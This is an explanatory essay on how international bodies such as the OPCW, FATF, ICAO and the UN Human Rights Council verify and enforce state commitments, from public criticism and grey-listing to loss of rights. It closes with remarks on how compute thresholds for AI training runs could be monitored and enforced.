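# How international bodies enforce commitments, from public criticism to sanctions, and how their powers could apply to AI compute and training runs

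## What an international body can do when a commitment is broken

An international body is an organisation that states create, usually by treaty, to manage a shared concern. Examples include the United Nations (UN), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Such a body has few powers beyond those in its founding treaty, and it has no police force. When a member breaks a commitment, the body can usually ask for an explanation, publish its findings, withdraw some benefit of membership, or refer the case to a body with stronger powers. States themselves impose the heaviest penalties, with the body's permission or on its orders.

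Volker Röben's *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions* (2008) traces an institution's power to impose sanctions either to its founding treaty or to a contract with the state concerned. Both rest on consent, so an institution has little power over a state that never joined. When chemical attacks were first reported in Syria in 2012 and 2013, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had no authority to investigate them, because Syria had not yet joined its founding treaty. The main exception is the UN Security Council, whose sanctions bind every UN member.

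### Verification, finding and response

Compliance means acting in line with a commitment, for whatever reason. Dealing with a suspected breach takes three steps. Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether a state is keeping its commitment. A finding of non-compliance is a formal decision by an authorized body that the state has broken the commitment. Enforcement means responding with action to end the breach, punish it or deter future ones.

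Separate groups often collect evidence of a breach, assess it and decide how to respond. At the OPCW, inspectors in the Technical Secretariat collect the evidence, an Executive Council of 41 states considers it, and a conference of all the member states decides what to do. Either the council or the conference can take a grave case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA's inspectors likewise work under a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the Security Council. Inspectors supply the facts, but as the course chapter *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* explains, states make the political decision about whether those facts amount to a breach and what should follow.

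Syria, which joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, shows how awkward this division can be. An OPCW fact-finding mission, set up in 2014, could establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. By early 2025 it had investigated 74 alleged attacks and confirmed 20. A separate team under a Security Council mandate identified the perpetrators in six of the eleven cases it examined (the Syrian government in four, Islamic State in two) before a Russian veto ended its work in 2017. OPCW members then voted, by majority, to create their own team to identify perpetrators. By February 2025 that team had named the Syrian government in five cases, and the members had suspended several of Syria's rights in the organisation. The veto did not prevent these findings because the OPCW could act by majority, but there is no such way around a veto when only the Security Council can order the response.

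Verification also varies widely between treaties. Dai, who studies how treaty bodies gather information, contrasts the routine and special inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the reports governments write about themselves, which most human rights bodies rely on heavily.

### The powers, from mild to severe

| Power | Who decides | Who carries it out | A body that has it |
|---|---|---|---|
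| Request for explanation | The secretariat, or a committee of member states | The state concerned, by answering | Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, through its secretariat and Implementation Committee |
| Published report | A committee of experts, under a mandate from member states | Other governments, the press and campaigners, who apply the pressure | International Labour Organization |
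| Blacklist | Member governments, by consensus | Governments and banks, which add checks or turn business away | Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering |
| Loss of rights or benefits | Member states, by vote | The body itself, by withholding votes, offices or aid | OPCW |
| Fine | A court with treaty powers over its members | The state pays; the European Commission can deduct unpaid sums from EU funds | European Union, through its Court of Justice |
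| Authorised retaliation | Member states, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body | The winning complainant, at its own border | WTO |
| Security Council sanctions | At least nine of the Council's fifteen members, with no veto | All UN members | UN Security Council |

The ranking is approximate. A blacklisted country can lose more money than a fined one, and the Financial Action Task Force, which has no founding treaty, can do more economic damage than many bodies that have one. The third column matters more than the ranking, because a body acting alone can withhold only its own votes, offices, aid and approval. Any heavier penalty needs states or companies that are willing to accept some of the losses.

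Most enforcement uses the measures in the top rows of the table. Röben calls persuasion probably one of the oldest methods and still the most common. A state reports on what it has done, and the body discusses the report and recommends changes. The implied threat is that the state will lose prestige if the findings become public. Even the Security Council sometimes works this way. Its resolutions against terrorist financing require states to report to special committees, which discuss the reports with the governments concerned.

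Some bodies offer help before they threaten penalties. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that expects to miss its targets can report itself and apply for technical and economic support. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave one branch of its compliance committee the job of assisting struggling states and another the power to make binding decisions against violators. Its penalties were extra obligations and the removal of rights.

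### Retorsion, countermeasures and sanctions

States can also respond on their own, and lawyers classify these responses by whether the act would ordinarily be legal. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN's expert body for setting down the rules of international law, lists limits on diplomatic contacts, embargoes and the end of voluntary aid as examples. A countermeasure would ordinarily be illegal, but an injured state may take one if another state broke the law first, and only to make that state stop and repair the damage.

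A country that stops selling aircraft engines to another needs no legal justification if it never promised to sell them. This is called retorsion. If a trade agreement obliges it to sell them, the embargo is a breach, and the country has to justify it as a countermeasure.

The justification is narrow. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It may not use force or target third countries, and its measure must be proportionate and as reversible as possible. It must suspend the measure once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. It need not respond in kind, since no state should copy some breaches, such as human rights abuses. The state "acts at its peril", because if it misjudged the facts and there was no breach, it is the wrongdoer. Good evidence is therefore valuable to the responding state as well as to the body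 that judges.

The Commission's rules cover countermeasures by the injured state, and its commentary describes countermeasures by other states as controversial and rarely used. This makes it unclear who may act when a country breaks a commitment owed to a whole group, since the breach may harm every member a little without singling out any one of them.

The Commission found the word "sanctions" imprecise and noted that the relevant chapter of the UN Charter uses only the term "measures". Here "sanctions" means economic, diplomatic or other restrictions, short of force, that states impose in response to a breach. In law, a sanction may be retorsion, a countermeasure, or the execution of a Security Council order. States can also agree to replace the general rules with their own, as they did in the WTO, where a complainant needs authorisation before it retaliates.

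### Why states keep commitments at all

How much these powers matter depends on what makes states comply, which scholars have debated for decades. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law". *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) pointed out that nobody had produced evidence for this, and that it was hard to see what such evidence would look like. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

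They nevertheless thought it more useful to assume that states tend to comply. Governments lack the time to keep reassessing whether every treaty serves their interests. They negotiated the terms to suit themselves, and officials follow rules out of habit as well as duty. On this view, few breaches are deliberate. More often, the treaty's wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the money, staff or control over its territory to do what it promised, or the required changes take years. The remedies are then clearer rules, better procedures for disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. This view, which became known as the managerial school, regards sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy".

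Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but denied that this proved much. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts about as few mistakes at its concerts as at those of a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they tend to avoid those that they or their partners would be tempted to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the promises were shallow. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

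In their model, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side can punish cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent. There is a limit because the model discounts future losses by 5 percent a period, so losing one unit in every future period is equivalent to losing 19 units today. A government will therefore cheat if cheating once gains it more than 19 times what it would then lose each period. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a limit would also exist under other assumptions.

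The historical evidence suggests, but does not prove, that deeper commitments go with stronger enforcement. Some agreements with weak enforcement required little change. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, commitments became deeper and enforcement became stronger too. States had used authorised sanctions only once under the WTO's predecessor, because the losing state could block them, and the WTO's founders removed that power. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are a counterexample, since they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that the collapse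 of the Soviet system was a large part of the reason for the cuts.

Some breaches result from neither ambiguity nor incapacity. After the great powers signed a naval treaty at Washington in the 1920s, Japan built the cruiser *Atago* 20 percent larger than it had announced, a breach that technical assistance would not have prevented.

The two schools disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly describing different kinds of commitment. Help and clarity will usually secure compliance when a commitment requires little, or requires something a government wants to do but cannot manage. But a record of compliance with easy treaties is little evidence that the same approach would work when a government has to give up something valuable. Compliance also doesn't guarantee that a treaty works. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas while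 the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

Some theories hold that breaking a commitment has consequences for a state even without formal punishment. Guzman (2008), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that a good record is valuable because it makes a state's next promise believable. Thompson describes reputation as one of three forces in Guzman's wider theory, alongside reciprocity (the fear that others will stop cooperating in turn) and retaliation (the fear of punishment). These forces can give selfish states reason to comply even without a court or police. Downs and Jones (2002) call reputation the "linchpin" of the leading theory of cooperation without central authority.

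Enforcement depends heavily on reputation, but reputation is a weak constraint. The government that breaks a promise may be out of office before the country's reputation suffers, and other states may judge an illegal act legitimate. Scholars also usually treat exclusion from future treaties as the consequence of a bad reputation, and a government that believes its security is at stake may consider that a minor loss. The law review article *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes a more serious consequence in such cases, which is that other states take the violation as a sign that the violator is a threat.

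Exclusion can also be a deliberate penalty. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use the title word to mean denying those who disobey the benefits of cooperation and membership. They find the practice in medieval Iceland, church law and modern treaties. In a summary for the blog Opinio Juris (2011), they stress that outcasting goes well beyond shaming, and cite the WTO. *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (2011), a reply on the same blog, argues instead that the pressure comes from states' dependence on one another. Exclusion therefore puts little pressure on a country that needs little from the group, and the group will find it hard to expel a country it cannot do without.

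### "After Detection—What?"

Arms control negotiators of the late 1950s spent much of their effort on how to detect cheating. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought they were neglecting the harder problem of how to respond to it. "Yet detecting violations is not enough", he wrote in *After Detection—What?* (1961), a Foreign Affairs article quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Even a government that expects to be caught has no reason to hold back if it expects little to happen afterward.

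Iklé's memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) lists four possible consequences of a violation: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military steps to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, and steps that go beyond restoration. The distinction between the last two matters because a violator that expects nothing worse than restoration risks only the benefits of the treaty, and it keeps any head start it has gained in the meantime.

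The reasoning fits into one line. A breach is deterred if

d × r × L > G

where *d* is the chance that others detect the breach, *r* the chance that they respond once they have detected it, *L* the loss that the response imposes, and *G* the gain from the breach. Take a treaty with good inspectors and timid members, so that *d* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.25. The chance that a violator suffers anything is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2, and the loss must exceed five times the gain. A breach worth $1 billion needs a penalty of more than $5 billion.

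Better inspection helps rather little when a response to a violation is unlikely. Suppose the members can fund only one improvement. Perfect detection would raise *d* to 1 and reduce the required loss to four times the gain. Doubling the chance of a response to 0.5, with detection unchanged, would reduce it to two and a half times the gain.

The condition is a simplification because it assumes that leaders weigh the odds calmly and have some idea what they are. The values of *L* and *G* are those the leaders perceive, including lost reputation and lost membership. Detection can also deter violations more than the formula suggests. Chayes and Chayes argued that a high probability of discovery lowers the expected benefit of a violation, however likely sanctions are. That is surely right for a breach that benefits the violator only while it stays secret.

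Downs and colleagues say that a punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it stood to gain, whether or not this is fair to either party. If detection and response are uncertain, the loss must be several times larger. The International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures tie the response to the injury suffered and forbid its use as punishment. An injured state acting alone may therefore be unable to lawfully impose a loss large enough to deter, except through retorsion, which those rules don't cover. States that want a larger penalty have to write it into the treaty beforehand.

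### Commitments about AI compute

Proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) often focus on compute, meaning either the processing capacity of AI chips or the total number of operations a task uses. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, and its size is measured in total FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, so 10,000 of them working at 40 percent of that rate would take about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount above which a developer must declare a training run or facility, obtain a licence for it, or not proceed at all. Thresholds are attractive because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable, and possibly more dangerous, models. Large runs also need many specialised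 chips, which few companies can make and which occupy buildings and draw power, so they are much easier to count than code or ideas. Compute is an imperfect measure because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. A government that expects a military or economic lead from a forbidden run has a large *G*, which makes a strict limit on training a deep commitment as Downs and colleagues use the term.

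## Public criticism and blacklists

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying a violator so that reputation and outside pressure change its conduct. An international body can do this with few resources and without a vote in the Security Council. Sometimes reputation alone is enough, because leaders care what other governments, their own voters and the press think of them. In other cases, third parties act on the publication for their own reasons. For example, a bank that closes accounts in a country on a money-laundering list is usually trying to avoid trouble with its own regulator, but the country still loses business.

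### Governments reviewing each other on human rights

The UN Human Rights Council, whose 47 members the General Assembly elects, relies almost entirely on reputational pressure. Since 2008 it has run the Universal Periodic Review, in which every UN member answers for its human rights record about every five years.

The review starts with three documents. The government writes a report on itself. The UN human rights office compiles what UN experts and committees have said about the country, and separately summarises submissions from campaigners and national human rights institutions. Other governments then question the country's delegation for three and a half hours in a public session in Geneva, and each speaker can make recommendations. Three governments, picked by lot, help write up the result. The country says which recommendations it supports and "notes" the others, which it cannot remove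 from the published report. The full Council adopts the report some months later, and the next review covers what the country has done since.

Nobody rules on whether the country has broken a treaty, and it decides which recommendations to accept. A friendly government can use its speaking time to praise the delegation and suggest that it continue its efforts. A government can also skip its own review. Israel did so in January 2013, though it attended one that October, and the United States did so in November 2025.

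In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten used these recommendations to study how relations between governments affect shaming. They found that governments go easier on their strategic partners than on their rivals, even though the country under review is more likely to accept a criticism from a partner than a similar one from a state with weaker ties to it.

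### Declared departures from aviation standards

In civil aviation, governments must report their own departures from the rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts safety and navigation standards as annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under Article 38, a state that cannot meet a standard, or prefers a different rule, must immediately tell ICAO how its practice differs. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to give notice or say what it plans to do. ICAO's governing council must then inform all other states.

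The purpose is mainly practical, since pilots flying into a country need to know if its controllers work to different rules. But a country that admits to falling below the minimum standards also gives others a legal reason to turn its aircraft away, because Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the issuing state's requirements meet those standards.

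This also gives governments a reason to keep quiet, and many notify late or not at all. ICAO therefore audits national aviation authorities, and publishes a warning when it finds a serious safety concern that the state has not fixed. It published one about Thailand in 2015, over how Thai officials certified airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes there. Thailand began recertifying its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The pressure came from governments that control access to their own airports and did not want unsafe aircraft landing there, not from any penalty imposed by ICAO.

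### Evidence on shaming

Human rights researchers have tested whether criticism works without this kind of help. Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), ran the first global statistical test, on 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. She measured criticism in Amnesty International's press releases and reports, human rights coverage in Newsweek and The Economist, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights, the Council's predecessor. She compared each year's criticism with the next year's abuses. She used a scale from 0 to 8 for political terror, which includes killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and a scale from 0 to 6 for violations of political rights such as fair elections. Her regressions controlled for earlier repression, wealth, population, democracy, war and treaty membership.

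Government terror rarely fell after criticism, and it sometimes rose. Countries that Amnesty criticised more heavily had slightly more terror the following year, and torture and disappearances tended to increase after broad criticism. Political rights often improved, but in the main regressions the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and it became clearer only in some of the later tests. Democracies responded no better than other governments, and neither did countries that had ratified the relevant treaties.

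Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the difference between terror and political rights. Leaders can pass an election law more easily than they can control every police officer and prison guard. Some leaders also use violence to cancel out the reforms they make under pressure. In Zimbabwe's 2008 election, for example, Robert Mugabe's supporters attacked the opposition until its candidate withdrew.

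Any harmful effect is small. In the main regression, criticism from all three sources at once was associated with a rise of less than 0.2 points on the terror scale, and that estimate was not statistically significant. Causation is also hard to establish, because campaigners may criticise governments that are already about to get worse. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this with factors that predict criticism but not repression, such as a country's record of missing votes at the UN. These predicted criticism only weakly in the tests on terror, and she advises particular caution about those results. Her study is better evidence that criticism seldom stops violence than that criticism increases it.

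Critics also choose their targets for reasons other than the severity of the abuse. Eleven countries had the worst possible terror score in 2000, but only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most. The ten also included the United States and the United Kingdom. A campaign group may reasonably focus on countries where it can get attention, but a government it criticises can then say that others have done worse and been criticised less.

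Outside criticism can even help a government at home. CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, a Stanford interview with Terman, describes her finding that such shaming is often counterproductive. An essay in Public Seminar recalls that in 2014 the US senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, a jailed dissident. Some people in China responded by suggesting a "Snowden Street" for the American embassy in Beijing. Once criticism looks like an insult from a rival, a leader looks weak for giving way and patriotic for refusing.

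OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* summarises research in which criticism from human rights organisations did not improve a government's conduct on its own. It helped when domestic groups were active in the country or when other governments and international bodies added pressure, and it helped most when both conditions held.

Public criticism can reduce the aid a government receives. In *The Cost of Shame* (2009), James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found that after the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned a government, the World Bank and other multilateral lenders committed substantially less to its country, but total aid from individual governments did not fall. A UN resolution may give multilateral lenders political cover to cut off a borrower, while donor governments still have their own trade and military ties to protect.

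In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons make the best case for regular public grades. They examine the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and more likely still once they were on its watch list. Part of this effect may come from American power, since US law allows Washington to withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier. The finding is also about passing laws, which is easier than enforcing them. Snyder (2019) thinks research gives "at best tenuous support" to the case for shaming, and points out that worldwide condemnation of the Trump administration for separating asylum seekers from their children achieved little.

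### How a country gets on and off the money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) runs the best-known system in which third parties impose the punishment. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug profits, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards, known as the 40 Recommendations. Among other things, these require countries to make money laundering a crime and to ensure that banks know who their customers are.

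A listing begins with a mutual evaluation, a process that *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes. The secretariat sets a timetable at least six months before the assessors' visit. A team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, reviews the country's laws and then spends about ten working days there. The team assesses whether the right laws exist and how well the system works in practice. At least 27 weeks pass before the members discuss the report in a plenary meeting, and the country can contest the draft in the meantime. The plenary decides the final text.

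A country that gets a bad report normally has time to fix the problems before it is listed. The members adopted Iraq's report in November 2024 and put Iraq on the grey list in June 2026, eight years after it last left the list. The grey list is for countries that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them under an agreed action plan. According to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*, Iraq's plan includes finding informal money-transfer businesses, regulating crypto companies and prosecuting more money launderers.

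Côte d'Ivoire completed the whole process in about two years, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). It joined the grey list on 25 October 2024 with a plan that covered bank supervision, investigations and information sharing. On 19 June 2026 the members judged the plan substantially complete, so assessors could visit to check that the reforms were real and likely to last. The members removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026.

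A country that makes too little progress can move to the black list, which has two levels. For some listed countries, FATF asks other governments to make their banks carry out extra checks. For the worst cases, it calls for countermeasures. FATF uses this term for restrictions on business with the country, which differ from the international law countermeasures described in the previous section.

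In June, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) put the grey list at 22 countries and territories. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). That leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. The black list still consists of Iran and North Korea, which face countermeasures, and Myanmar, which faces extra checks. FATF's members warned Myanmar that they would consider countermeasures if it had not made further progress by February 2027, and gave Vietnam until the same date to show tangible improvement.

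### Why banks respond

FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. But its members promise to write its standards into their own laws, and their regulators can fine banks that break those laws.

Much of the pressure passes through correspondent accounts. A bank in Abidjan with no branch in New York needs an account at an American bank to send and receive dollars. The American bank earns a fee, but it may face an investigation and a large fine if criminals use the account. Having to run more checks makes the account less worth keeping.

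A new list can change this calculation overnight. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks load official country ratings into software that screens payments. When a country's rating changes, the software may stop payments it used to approve automatically and send them to an employee for review. These reviews take time and money, and some banks end the relationship.

The grey list itself requires none of this. FATF does not ask for extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, and it warns banks against cutting off whole classes of customers. In the United States, as National Law Review explains, a bank's duties come from domestic law, which requires it to judge the risk of each relationship. The European Union goes further by keeping its own list of high-risk countries, based largely on FATF's, and requiring banks to apply extra checks to business with them. Even without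 such a rule, a compliance officer has little reason to take a chance, because keeping a criminal customer could lose the bank far more than the small fee it gives up by dropping a harmless one.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this process market enforcement. Banks and investors use the list as a guide to risk and restrict a listed country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to comply. On this account, the government may act before anyone withdraws money because it expects withdrawals.

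### What a listing costs

Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. Morse studied lending by foreign banks from 2010 to 2015 and found that listing was associated with a fall of about 15 percent. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) used records from the SWIFT payment-messaging network and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from the rest of the world, with no consistent change in the number they sent. This pattern fits the banking explanation, since the banks that become more cautious are mainly foreign.

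The most widely quoted estimate is larger. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 percent of GDP when a country joins the grey list. Their regressions covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which had been on the list. A country in trouble may lose investment and get listed for the same reasons, so they assembled 2,842 possible control variables, many of them combinations of basic economic data. They used lasso, a machine-learning method, to pick the ones that best predicted either capital flows or a listing, and kept both sets in the final regression.

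The 7.6 percent is a share of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, it means $1.9 billion less coming in each quarter, which is 1.9 percent of annual GDP. The loss would reach 7.6 percent of annual GDP only if inflows stayed that low for four quarters, and Kida and Paetzold's charts show them recovering after the initial fall. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. It depends on the period counted, too, and drops to 4.8 percent when they use one quarter on either side of the listing instead of three.

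Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, used newer data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They estimate that inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same imaginary country. They put the total cost at about 1 percent of annual GDP. As a check, they compared flows just before and after FATF published its decision, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recover only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list, possibly because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

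Their sample includes rich countries, but even in emerging and developing countries alone, they find that capital inflows fall by about 2.5 percent of quarterly GDP, a third of the IMF paper's figure. The gap between the two estimates probably has more to do with differences in years, controls and statistical methods. Neither study counts money that shifts to cash couriers, informal transfer networks or crypto, so both overstate the loss if some payments only change route.

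Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question the market explanation and doubt that listing has a general financial effect. Gaps in the economic data had left only ten listed countries in Morse's regression. When all 47 countries listed in the period are included, the fall in bank lending shrinks to less than 3 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Tests on foreign direct investment and World Bank aid show no clear effect either. One possible reason is that banks already consult many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so they may learn little from FATF's verdict on a whole country.

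The two sets of results may be partly compatible. The studies that find large losses cover the few quarters around a listing, while the null result compares all of a country's time on the list with its time off it. A sharp but short drop would show up in the first kind of test and be diluted in the second. But Lagarda and Verastegui's finding of incomplete recovery counts against that explanation. Some loss of inflows around the announcement seems likely, especially for poorer countries, but 7.6 percent is at the high end and so is a poor guide to the typical loss.

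The threat can work even if the average loss is small, because many leaders expect a large one. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of a blacklist concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". Governments hire consultants to prepare for their evaluations, and bankers press them to pass the necessary laws. The threat could therefore fade if governments came to believe the sceptical studies.

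### New laws and actual enforcement

Listing has a clearer effect on legislation. Morse found that listed countries were quicker to adopt laws that met FATF's standard on terrorist financing. Such laws are easy to check, and a parliament can pass one in weeks.

Lagarda and Verastegui point out that their results show financial pressure on governments but do not show whether money laundering declined. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Banks do not always follow the rules either. In field experiments, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman approached banks around the world as fictitious customers whose profiles should have raised suspicion, and many banks were willing to serve them.

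FATF has tried to deal with this by grading results as well as laws, and by sending assessors back before it removes a country from its list. Its latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on results. Removal did not end FATF's scrutiny of Iraq, which returned to the list after eight years. Iraq's earlier reforms may not have lasted, or FATF may now expect more.

### Poor countries and powerful ones

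The system is hardest on the countries least able to meet its requirements. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that assessors found low effectiveness in 84 percent of the outcomes they graded in the world's least developed countries. These governments have too few trained investigators and bank supervisors, and much of their economy runs on cash. A listing then makes foreign finance scarcer, and people who had no part in the failure lose bank accounts or pay more to receive money from relatives abroad. Al-Jarani notes in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* that the rules on terrorist financing borrowed heavily from laws that had targeted drug cartels and organised crime. Poor countries are therefore using scarce staff to run a system that others built for different problems.

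FATF has made some concessions. In 2024 it changed its criteria so that the least developed countries would normally not face a listing review unless they posed a significant risk, and would have longer to improve before a review. In October 2026 it agreed to tailor its assessments to countries with little capacity, without changing its standards. Its defenders can also argue that weak financial controls harm a country's own citizens, because corrupt officials launder money too.

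Critics also say that powerful states escape listing. FATF's members decide by consensus, so they judge themselves and their allies. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on disclosing who really owns a company. Congress passed a disclosure law at the start of 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. No G7 country, including the United States, has ever been on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but resisted Ukrainian calls to blacklist it. Findley and his colleagues found that banks in the leading financial powers were among the worst offenders in their experiments.

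Membership and wealth do not guarantee protection from listing. FATF has grey-listed several of its own members, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and rich places such as Monaco and Kuwait have been on the list this year. These cases contradict the claim that FATF lists only poor outsiders, but they do not show that it would list the largest economies, where a listing would do the most to disrupt other members' own banks. Members adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October, and it is due for publication in December 2026. A harsh report would show that the assessors can criticise the most powerful member, but not that the other members were willing to list it.

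### When publicity works

Under Morse's theory, banks and investors must trust the assessing body, and the countries it monitors must compete for their money. The human rights and aviation cases suggest a third condition, that the standard be clear enough for outsiders to tell whether a country has met it. Thailand knew which certificates it had to reissue, and Côte d'Ivoire had an agreed plan and a visit to confirm that the plan had been carried out. But a government that accepts a recommendation to "strengthen protections" can claim to have met it whatever it does.

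Bodies that publicly rank or criticize governments can easily lose trust. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments changed laws to improve their rank. The Bank ended the report in 2021 after investigators found irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. The UN Commission on Human Rights also lost trust, because governments with terrible human rights records sat on it and voted on the records of others.

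The audience matters most, and it needs something to withhold from the target and a reason to withhold it. Monaco depends partly on banking, so it could not ignore the grey list for long. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for years, but other sanctions had already cut them off from much of international finance, so a worse rating could do little further harm.

The same conditions would apply to promises about AI. The general pledges of responsible development common in voluntary AI accords give an assessor very little to grade. A compute threshold is much easier to grade, if someone can measure the training run. AI developers also depend on chip makers, cloud companies, lenders and insurers, any of which could refuse to deal with a violator. Banks check FATF's lists because their regulators can punish them if they deal with criminals. Chip and cloud companies would need a comparable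 reason to turn away a large customer.

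## Withdrawal of rights, assistance and trade benefits

An international body can exclude a violator from something the body or its members control. It may take away the state's vote, stop helping it, or ask other members to end some of their trade with it. Hathaway and Shapiro's term "outcasting" covers all of these. Treaties often offer benefits to attract members, and the body can later withhold those benefits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry and the IAEA's support for nuclear energy. The IAEA's board can respond to a breach by suspending assistance or membership rights, according to *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*.

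### Syria's lost vote

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the conference of all OPCW members restrict a state's rights if the state misses the Executive Council's deadline for fixing a breach. If a banned activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference can also recommend collective measures to its members.

No state has a veto over these decisions. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the council acts by a two-thirds vote of its members. The conference must first seek consensus, but after a cooling-off period it can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting.

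For more than twenty years the members preferred not to use Article XII. When the United States and Russia fell behind in destroying their stockpiles, other members briefly considered using it but decided that would be unwise. Officials handled smaller failures with reminders, deadlines and help in drafting laws. The United States did not declare its chemical industry in the treaty's first years because it had been slow to pass the necessary legislation. Trapp judges that these cooperative methods worked reasonably well, if sometimes slowly, until Syria.

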